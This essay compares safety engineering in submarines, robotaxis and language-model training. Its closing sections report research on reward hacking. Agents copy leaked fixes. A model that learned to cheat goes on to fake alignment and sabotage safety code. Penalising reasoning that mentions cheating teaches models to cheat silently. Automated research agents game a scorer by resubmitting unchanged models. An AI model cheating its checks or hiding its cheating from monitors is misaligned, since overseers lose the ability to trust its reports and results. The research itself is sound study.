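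For every part inside that boundary, the Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence, including weld records, test results and material certificates, signed by the people who did the work. A part without this record fails certification, even if it is well made. When workers open a certified system for repair, they must document the work and retest the system. Developers of a neural network couldn't produce a comparable record, because an individual weight has no specified function for an inspector to check.

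Three separate groups handle each submarine. The division of work looks quite different from the one the Columbia board found at NASA:

| | Shuttle in 2003 | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Manages cost and schedule | Shuttle programme | Programme manager |
| Sets technical requirements | Shuttle programme | Technical authority |
| Grants exceptions | Shuttle programme | Technical authority |
| Checks compliance | Safety staff who depend largely on the programme for money | Separate safety and quality office |
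| Can stop approval | No fully independent safety office | Any of the three |

The programme manager still has to present the evidence in person and attest that the submarine is safe, with the other two groups in the room. People who like the bridge comparison might reasonably worry that builders will stop caring about safety once someone else is responsible for it, and this requirement addresses that worry.

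Auditors examine the evidence for each submarine when the submarine is new and after major maintenance. They also periodically audit the shipyards, the fleet and the Navy's headquarters. In annual training, staff watch a film about Thresher and listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The Navy also had an easier decision than NASA did. After Thresher sank, the Navy let uncertified submarines keep sailing under depth limits, so it could refuse certification without losing the use of the vessel. NASA had no similar way to restrict the shuttle and keep flying it while waiting for a better fuel tank.

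### What the record shows

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, an average of one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in October 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion wasn't SUBSAFE-certified, and the Navy has never lost a certified submarine.

If losses had continued at the old rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years. The chance of losing one or none would have been less than 1 in 10,000, so submarines almost certainly became safer. But the old rate includes the primitive boats of the 1910s and 1920s. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963, the Navy lost only three submarines, one after a battery fire, one after a collision, and Thresher. At that rate, it would have lost about seven more by 2003, and the chance of losing one or none would have been about 1 percent.

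That is still good evidence that something improved, but it is weaker evidence for SUBSAFE, which isn't meant to prevent battery fires or collisions. Of the three losses, only Thresher began with the kind of failure SUBSAFE targets. At a rate of one such loss every 18 years, the Navy would have had roughly a 10 percent chance of going 40 years without another by luck alone. Scorpion wasn't certified, but Sullivan said that the evidence pointed to causes SUBSAFE would not have addressed. If so, its loss is little evidence that certification works.

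A 2005 accident provides some further evidence in the programme's favour. USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor, but the hull held and the crew managed to surface, which is what SUBSAFE is supposed to make possible. Nobody can know whether an older submarine would have survived the same collision.

The record also can't show which part of SUBSAFE was responsible for its success. The Navy introduced the narrow scope, the evidence requirements and the audits in the 1960s, but it didn't create the independent safety and quality office until 1985. By then it had gone 17 years without losing a submarine. It created the office because it suspected that standards were slipping. A senior review soon confirmed this, finding that years of success had made people complacent and that some now treated the requirements as goals. Sullivan said that the loss of Challenger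 had added urgency to the review. According to the website of NAVSEA, the Navy command responsible for ships, he warned in a later lecture that complacency leads to another tragedy.

Complete paperwork can also be false, and an auditor who only reads the records can't tell whether test results were invented. From 1985 to 2017, the chief metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified test results for steel castings that shipbuilders used in submarine hulls. The castings came with the required evidence, and the Navy's checks missed the fraud for three decades. She pleaded guilty to fraud in 2021. No submarine is known to have failed because of it, perhaps because designers leave a margin for weaker steel.

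### Where safety engineers should sit

Nancy Leveson, who advised the Columbia board, treats SUBSAFE as a model in *Engineering a Safer World*. She argues that safety engineers should be independent of project management but not of engineering. They should work within design teams, where they can influence early decisions, but report to someone outside the project with enough standing that senior leaders will listen. She opposes putting them in an assurance department that only reviews finished designs.

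This fits what went wrong at NASA better than a demand for independence alone. Independence would have freed Columbia's safety staff to object, but without learning more about the shuttle, they would have known too little to raise many objections. The 737 MAX fits too, because both independence and integration were lacking there.

The main objection to separate safety staff is that they lose touch with the design. They see documents instead of hardware, hear about changes late, and gradually come to know the rules better than the machine. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, avoids this problem by separating safety from design much less. According to SpaceRef, its director, Admiral Bowman, told Congress that he was also its chief safety officer and learned of safety issues as they happened. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted approvingly that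 responsibility for safety there lies with the engineers who own the technical requirements, not with an oversight office.

By 2003, the nuclear Navy had run its reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. This is statistically compatible with an accident rate of up to about 1 in 1,800 reactor-years, but it is an impressive record for an organisation whose chief designer is also its chief safety officer. The record probably depends on unusual conditions, very different from those facing a manager with a launch next month and a budget to meet. The director serves at least eight years, and the fleet, which wants the submarines at sea, can't change the reactors' operating limits.

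Safety engineers who sit with the designers may become too loyal to them. The Columbia board worried about this at Kennedy, where quality inspectors belonged to the department that prepared the shuttles. Boeing's delegated assessors had a similar conflict. Leveson's arrangement reduces the danger by giving the engineers a different boss, but that does little about friendships or a shared belief that the design is sound. Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE guard against the opposite risk, that headquarters staff will become unfamiliar with the machines. Naval Reactors rotates people from headquarters into the field, and many submarine designers and senior managers go to sea on the vessels they have approved.

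All of these arrangements need people who are good enough to design the system but willing to check it instead. At NASA, careers in safety had lost prestige before the Columbia accident. Even the Navy found such people hard to keep. NAVSEA began a recruitment drive in 1998 and hired more than 1,000 engineers, but so many others left that the net gain was only 300. Sullivan told Congress he was worried about having enough engineers to oversee submarine work properly in the near future.

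## Self-driving cars and the problem of a safe stop

In self-driving cars, trained neural networks already make decisions that can kill people. Unlike an airliner in flight, a car in trouble can stop. A self-driving car therefore seems a good candidate for a separate safety component, which would watch the complicated driving system and stop the car when something went wrong. But two events in San Francisco, in 2023 and 2025, suggest that stopping a car safely can require nearly as much understanding of the road as driving it.

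### How a robotaxi divides the work

A robotaxi carries passengers without a driver. It usually senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Perception software, much of it trained on examples, groups these signals into objects, labels each one (as a car or a pedestrian, for example) and tracks its movement. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next, and a planner chooses the robotaxi's path and speed.

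Developers add other systems to this main one. A collision checker looks for anything in the car's path, whether or not the perception software has identified it. Waymo, the largest American operator, says in its safety reports that its cars have a second computer that can stop the car, a separate collision-avoidance system, and backup braking, steering and power. Remote staff give guidance when the software can't determine what to do, but the software normally still does the driving.

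Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis until 2023, planned for failures in steps. The steps appear in an engineering analysis that Cruise (2024) published after an accident:

| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Finishes its shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair |
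| 3 | A fault that threatens its ability to drive | Pulls over at the side of the road and parks |
| 4 | Loss of part of the main driving system | Slows gradually under backup control while steering away from places such as intersections |
| 5 | Loss of the whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

This is graceful degradation, much like the A320's control laws, but a robotaxi has no pilot to take over at the lowest level. The last three states all end with a parked car that someone has to collect.

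### What counts as a safe stop

A vehicle that can't continue its trip must reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition". The term comes from SAE International, which publishes the standard definitions of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that it means only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk need not be the lowest available, and the SAE document excludes safety from its scope. A car stopped in the middle of a junction could therefore meet the definition, as could one in a parking bay.

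The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith has spent four years pressing SAE to set a minimum standard for such a stop. Smith writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which he considers unfortunate. The new name would at least be more accurate, though it wouldn't specify where a car may stop.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Run-time assurance is a general method for using a controller that engineers don't fully trust. The computer scientist Lui Sha developed an early version, the simplex architecture, in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, thoroughly verified controller when the machine nears an unsafe state. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controls used the simpler, well-tested control laws of the 747.

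The method is attractive for neural networks because engineers don't have to prove that the network is safe, only that the monitor will detect trouble in time and that the fallback is safe from whatever state the machine is in at that moment.

Suppose a car is travelling at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second. Its backup brakes take 0.3 seconds to act and then reduce its speed by 7 metres per second every second. To stop, it needs

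11.2 × 0.3 + 11.2² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 12.3 metres

If the monitor checks the road ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.1 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch while the obstacle is still at least 13.4 metres away. On a wet road that halves the braking force, the stopping distance rises to 21.3 metres, so a monitor set for a dry road will act 9 metres too late. A monitor always set for a wet road will brake for many people who were never in danger, and hard braking can cause crashes.

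The calculation is easy to verify, but its inputs, such as the presence of an object 13 metres ahead, are not. If the monitor gets these inputs from the same perception software as the main controller, it will miss whatever the main controller misses.

### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. A pedestrian who was crossing against the signal walked across the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her at about 19 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

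The Cruise car stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent, the consultancy that wrote the analysis for Cruise, traced this movement to the software that selected the car's response to a collision. The car was supposed to stay where it was after a frontal impact with a person, and to pull over out of traffic after a less severe impact. The software used the perception system's record of nearby objects to determine where the impact had been. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that the lidar units used for this detected only her raised leg, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

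The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop.

Pulling over is a reasonable fallback when nobody is under the car. The monitor failed to establish whether anyone was, partly because it relied on the same object tracks as the rest of the driving system. A left-side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software never identified or tracked them after the impact.

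A much simpler monitor, which tracked the car's wheels, ended the movement. Her body resisted the car's motion, so one wheel turned by a different amount from the others. The monitor detected this and put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. Koopman says the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The monitor worked without any information about pedestrians, but it was slow, and the car came to rest nearly nine seconds after hitting her.

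Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As at the English chemical reactor, the parts worked as designed. The National Academies note that ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard, deals with this kind of hazard, in which a system works as intended but meets a situation it can't handle.

It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact, about when she landed in its lane. The car sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before the impact. Koopman takes this to mean that an immediate response would have avoided the collision. That is true, but only if the car needed no time to recognise her.

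His better argument is about what the car had detected earlier. It was tracking both the Nissan and the pedestrian, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but the planner checked only whether either would enter the car's own path. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. At that moment the Cruise car was still more than 20 metres from the place where it would hit her, and by Exponent's figures it needed about 6.5 metres to stop. A car designed to brake hard when a person is hit in the next lane would probably have stopped well short of her. But Exponent thought that the collision might have been unavoidable even then, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it.

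After the impact, the car did worse than an attentive human driver, who Exponent agreed would have got out to look. Cruise's remote assistants connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision. He suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to get cars out of the way quickly instead, because stranded Cruise cars had been blocking streets and attracting complaints.

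Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems and said in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that, with the update, the car would have stayed still. It estimated that, without the update, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to three years.

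Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging when they briefed state and federal regulators the next day. California suspended the company's permits three weeks later, and Cruise never resumed its driverless service. It had gone out of business by the time the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation in its *ODI Resume* (2025).

### Hundreds of Waymo cars in a blackout

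Two years later, Waymo's cars had nearly the opposite problem, which was that they waited for help before moving. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, almost a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark over a large area.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was young. The checks had worked well in smaller outages, and even in this one Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals.

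Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. The first signals failed around noon, and its cars coped for several hours. At about 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and the assistants fell behind. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Over 96 percent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself.

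The total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. It also doesn't show how long the worst stops lasted or where they happened.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If the cars send 35 requests a minute, they get answers fairly promptly. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After ten minutes 100 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another two and a half minutes. All of them are being cautious by waiting, but some are blocking the cars behind them.

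This was a common-cause failure, like the frozen sensors and shared hydraulics that defeat an airliner's backups. Remote help works as a backup when cars need it at different times, but a blackout makes many cars need it at once and can weaken the other backups too. Mobile networks also failed, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 pm because some of its buildings had lost power. Crews retrieving stranded cars would have had to drive through the same congestion.

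The city's account is more critical. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most of the reports came after Waymo had suspended its service, because taking no new passengers didn't move the cars already stuck. One car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another was in the way of firefighters at the substation where the blackout began. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of the calls on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. First responders moved at least four cars themselves, but Waymo knew of only two.

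The agency admits that its records are incomplete and that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. But an ambulance couldn't get past, which is strong evidence that a stationary car can endanger people far from it.

Testing one car at a time would probably not have revealed this hazard, because a single robotaxi waiting three minutes at a junction is only a nuisance. A few hundred doing so can block the routes that fire engines need. San Francisco therefore wants regulators to require more extensive emergency plans as an operator's fleet grows. Waymo told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules needed to address.

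Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out. Its director of product management told a city hearing that cars in such an area won't need to ask a remote assistant about traffic lights that are out (ABC7 News, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo also apologised at the hearing and agreed that operators rely too much on first responders to remove disabled cars.

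The change should shorten the queue. It also removes a human check at junctions where other drivers are behaving unusually, so it is safe only if the cars can handle those junctions without that check. Because one message now affects every car in an area, a mistaken message would also be a common cause of failure.

### Are robotaxis safer than human drivers?

Despite these events, Waymo's cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers do. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the most detailed peer-reviewed comparison, which covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January of that year. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with the federal regulator and compared them with human crash records for similar vehicles on similar roads in the same places. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse. At intersections,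 they had 96 percent fewer collisions with other vehicles that involved a reported injury, with a confidence interval of 87 to 99 percent.

Waymo has kept updating these figures on its website. An update covering 127 million miles through September 2025 put the reduction at about 90 percent for serious injuries and about 80 percent for all injuries.

Waymo supplies the mileage and employs the researchers, although anyone can check the crash reports. The crash rate of human drivers is harder to measure, because police never hear about many minor crashes and researchers have to estimate the number. Insurance claims offer a partial check. In a 2024 study with Waymo, the insurer Swiss Re found 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25 million miles than it would expect from human drivers. Several errors would all have to favor Waymo to account for differences this large.

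The data is much weaker evidence about deaths. The US has roughly 1.3 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A fleet with the same death rate would still have about a one in five chance of driving 127 million miles without a death.

Crash rates also miss some of the harm in both San Francisco events. An ambulance that arrives late because a robotaxi is in the way doesn't count as a robotaxi crash. A fleet can also have a good average crash rate despite a rare and serious flaw. Koopman recounts that after the dragging, Cruise's chief executive defended keeping the fleet on the road partly by pointing to its overall safety record. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by then. The company later estimated that they would have had to drive at least twice that far before a single collision of this kind could be expected.

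### Could other people have built the safety layer?

Engineers can design some of a robotaxi's safety equipment with little knowledge of how the car drives. They could design a second brake circuit without knowing how the car's networks recognise pedestrians, and the brakes would work equally well under a different driving system. The wheel monitor that stopped the Cruise car is similar. It checks whether the wheels are turning as they should, which is much easier to specify than whether the road is clear.

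To decide whether a car should stay put or pull over after a collision, its designers need to know what it hit, where that person or object is now, what its sensors can't see, and how wrong its map might be. They would have to study the perception system closely, and to reduce the mistakes they found, they would mostly have to improve it. Those improvements would also help the car in ordinary driving. Waymo's remedy for blackouts likewise makes its cars less obstructive and better at getting passengers home.

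A separate team could avoid much of this by choosing a cruder rule, such as never moving after a collision until a person has checked the scene. That rule would have spared the pedestrian in 2023. But it makes the car depend on remote assistants, and in a large earthquake hundreds of cars might have minor collisions within a minute and then all have to wait for an assistant.

The case for separate safety engineers is stronger than that for a separate safety component. Cruise employees used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" when they discussed whether anyone could expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an accident. Koopman replies that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable shouldn't override methodical safety engineering. He proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every pedestrian and cyclist nearby, including anyone underneath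 it. A safety engineer could have written that requirement without knowing how to train a neural network, but Cruise would have needed its perception engineers to meet it.

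## Training language models from human feedback

Engineers can design a robotaxi's second brake circuit separately from its driving software. A language model has few such separate parts. Developers can put filters and monitoring around the model, but to change the model itself they have to adjust its weights, and the same weights determine both how useful and how safe it is.

The best-known way of adjusting language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people prefer. Researchers who wanted to make AI safer did much of the early work on RLHF, which then became a foundation of ChatGPT and other commercial chatbots. RLHF is therefore a good case for studying whether safety research can avoid advancing capability.

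### From comparisons to a trained model

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, so it may continue a request instead of carrying it out. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-3. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more requests for stories.

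They turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which wrote the story, in three steps:

1. People wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (the texts that users give a model), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. People ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
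3. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to make the language model give answers that the reward model scored highly.

The reward model gives each answer a single number. If answers A and B score a and b, the predicted chance that a person will prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is 50 percent. If the first scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 percent, and if it scores three points higher, about 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. A ranking of nine answers is especially useful because it contains 36 choices between two answers.

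The scores are least reliable for answers unlike any that people ranked. If the reward model has learned that people like thorough answers, for instance, a language model trained only to raise its score might learn to write endless ones. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that came out of the first step:

training reward = score − β × ln(p_new ÷ p_start)

Here p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the new and starting models give this answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points, and one that has become a thousand times as likely loses 0.69. The model can still change a great deal, but only towards answers whose scores improve by more than the penalty.

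### What InstructGPT gained and lost

About 40 contractors supplied the answers and rankings. OpenAI chose them partly for how well they spotted harmful text in a screening test. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Two contractors agreed about which answer was better roughly 73 percent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model with the preferences of these contractors and the OpenAI researchers who instructed them, not with human values in general.

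The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. That fell to 71 percent when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt with examples of good answers, which suggests that GPT-3 already had some of the abilities InstructGPT displayed.

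The extra training produced this large gain in capability with less than 2 percent of the computation that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. The researchers, who belonged to OpenAI's alignment team, concluded that spending more on alignment would serve the company's customers better than training larger models, which is as much a business argument for alignment work as a safety one.

The effects on safety were mixed. On tasks where answers should have used only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3. This advantage disappeared without that instruction, and InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. The contractors had put helpfulness first during training. InstructGPT usually followed harmful instructions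 too, so aligning a model with its user does not make it safe when the user wants something harmful.

InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called such a loss an "alignment tax" and worried that a high tax would give people a reason to use more capable but less aligned models.

They reduced the tax by mixing some of the original pretraining into the third step, so the model kept training on text prediction while it learned from the contractors' preferences. The contractors liked its answers about as much as before. With this change, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on a test of common sense but still lagged on reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the drift penalty worked less well because it lowered the scores the reward model gave and never fully restored reading comprehension.

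The performance lost by making a model safer can also depend on the model's size. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. In one set of tests on models trained to write code, the prompt made small models worse but improved models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights. In a word prediction test, it made models of every size slightly worse. Making a model safer can therefore improve or reduce its performance, depending on its size and the task, whereas a simple comparison with bridges would suggest that safety always makes a system work better.

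### Did safety researchers speed up AI?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, in November 2022. By January 2023, it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. That month, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing RLHF. He had worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

Paul Christiano argued that researchers have to build the simple version of a method before they can study how it fails. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards whatever looks good to people, so it should break down on tasks whose results they can't judge, and he wanted researchers to reach those tasks early. He also thought RLHF research had little commercial effect, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once they needed it. He believed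 that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made later progress more abrupt. He guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs the forum where it appeared, called RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had advanced capabilities as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that people were impressed mainly because ChatGPT was easy to use and they hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved. He thought a version trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

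Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first seemed. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 percent of the total, a share Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building AGI.

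They still disagreed about how much better RLHF is than imitation. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73 percent of the time to a model of the same size that OpenAI had trained only to imitate good answers. This gives Habryka some support, although a preference in a test isn't the same as commercial value. Habryka also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly towards users in early 2023 that he considered it unviable as a product. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, though another commenter thought the problem was poor imitation training.

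If Habryka is right about Bing, RLHF sped up AI partly by making chatbots well behaved enough to sell. Kohli would then be right that safety work helps a project succeed, which would also explain why some safety researchers regret working on RLHF.

Another commenter argued that RLHF research could not have done any good on balance, because the researchers had achieved nothing if companies would have developed the method anyway, and had made AI more capable if not. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently matters even if somebody would have done it eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair answer, but it means that the benefits also depend on timing. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by a year, they made differential progress only if they used that year to learn something about safety that they would otherwise have learned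 too late.

Christiano conceded that this was a weak point. The more advanced methods he had hoped to build on RLHF turned out to need models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF. He also said that work on RLHF doesn't automatically count as alignment research, and that people should justify each project by the failures it addresses.

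### When learning to cheat spreads

A model trained with automatic checks instead of human judgements can sometimes pass a check by exploiting a weakness in it, which researchers call reward hacking. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes AI agents that were supposed to repair faults in published software. Some found the official repair and copied it, which raised their scores without making them any better at repairing software. Xiaomi's developers therefore had a commercial reason to remove leaked solutions from the tasks, look for other loopholes and check for cheating throughout training.

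Learning to cheat in training may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which they gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training programme that they knew it could cheat on. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and sabotage code for safety research, although they had not rewarded it for any of this.

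The researchers next applied ordinary RLHF with chat-like prompts. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The researchers had deliberately chosen tasks with loopholes, so the experiment shows that cheating can spread in this way, but not how often it does in normal training.

One remedy was to prevent the cheating, and another was to make the safety training more varied. A third, called inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This is probably because rewarding a model for cheating against people's wishes also teaches it to disregard their wishes in other situations, which doesn't happen when the model has permission to cheat.

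Other experiments suggest that the method can limit the cheating itself. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly 100 percent of the time when their prompts included an added instruction, and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. For *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers and colleagues trained a small model entirely on examples of cheating. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before. It apparently learned about programming from the examples without picking up the habit of cheating.

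The protection is incomplete. Anthropic warns that it may be hard to predict which instruction will work, and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) points out that any user can bring the behaviour back by typing the instruction or something similar. It also cites research that found only partial protection during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has still used the method in some high-risk training of Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

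Africa and Holmes replace the instruction with an invented word that users can't type. They tested this on a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. With an ordinary instruction, 32 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when someone typed the instruction back in. With the invented word, 0.1 percent were. They conclude that their method hides the bad behaviour rather than deleting it.

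A rival method tries to delete the bad behaviour. Developers direct what the model learns from flagged examples into extra weights, which they remove before release. This comes close to making bad behaviour a separate component, but it can also make the model less capable. Africa and Holmes compared the two methods on models trained with examples of cheating at programming. One model wrote correct code for 63 percent of problems under the invented-word method, but only 32 percent under the deletion method. For another model the gap was much smaller, 56 percent against 50. The examples had probably taught programming and cheating together, so removing what the model had learned about cheating also removed some of its programming ability.

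### Why developers should be careful about scoring written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it to find out why a model did something. The reasoning is most informative when training hasn't encouraged the model to make it look good.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for copying a published repair and nothing if it tries the task honestly and fails. It often writes in its reasoning that it is going to copy, so the developers deduct 2 points whenever the reasoning mentions copying. Copying openly now earns −1, honest failure earns 0, and copying without mentioning it still earns 1. Training therefore favours silent copying. The developers see much less evidence of cheating, but the model may be cheating as often as before.

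Rewarding reasoning that sounds honest or careful has the same flaw, since the model can learn to produce the right phrases even when they have no connection with its answer. Penalising the cheating itself is safer if the developers can detect it some other way, though the reasoning may still leave out things that affected the answer. Training for correct answers also changes the reasoning, but mainly by making it more useful for the task, so it is less likely to teach the model to hide anything.

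People who know nothing about training can read a model's reasoning, but how much they learn from it depends on what its trainers chose to reward. This makes it harder to leave monitoring to a separate team.

### Repairing faults afterwards

Developers would have less reason to worry about what a model picks up during its main training if they could reliably repair it afterwards. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could make such repairs for ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (going along with a user's false beliefs).

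For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to improve a small model with roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. Each agent read about earlier attempts, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They never saw the benchmark questions and weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

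The score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance each method closed. For example, raising a benchmark result from 60 percent to 80 percent closes half of the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, instead of the 40 percent an ordinary average would give. This stopped agents from succeeding by improving only on the easier benchmarks.

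The agents improved the scores for all ten faults. Their leading methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not known about, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the repaired models did better than the originals in almost every case.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults. For each fault, the best automated method beat the best human idea, taking about six hours on average to do so. But each person had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing results, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

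The loss of capability was small, as far as the researchers could tell. They tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected any method that caused a statistically clear loss on one of them. Some automated methods and some of the human ideas failed this check, so some repairs carry an alignment tax. Even a method that passes may carry a small one. On a 500-question test, a model could drop from 60 percent to 56 percent and still pass, because the uncertainty is about four points either way. The researchers didn't test other abilities, such as programming.

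About three-quarters of the methods trained a model partly on its own answers. This suggests that the models could often behave well already, and that the training mainly made them do so more consistently. Such repairs are fairly good examples of differential progress, because they reduce a fault without adding much to the model's capabilities.

The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor that read their work, including their written reasoning, found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Judging by the submissions alone, this could easily pass for an honest attempt to replicate a result, but one agent had written that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

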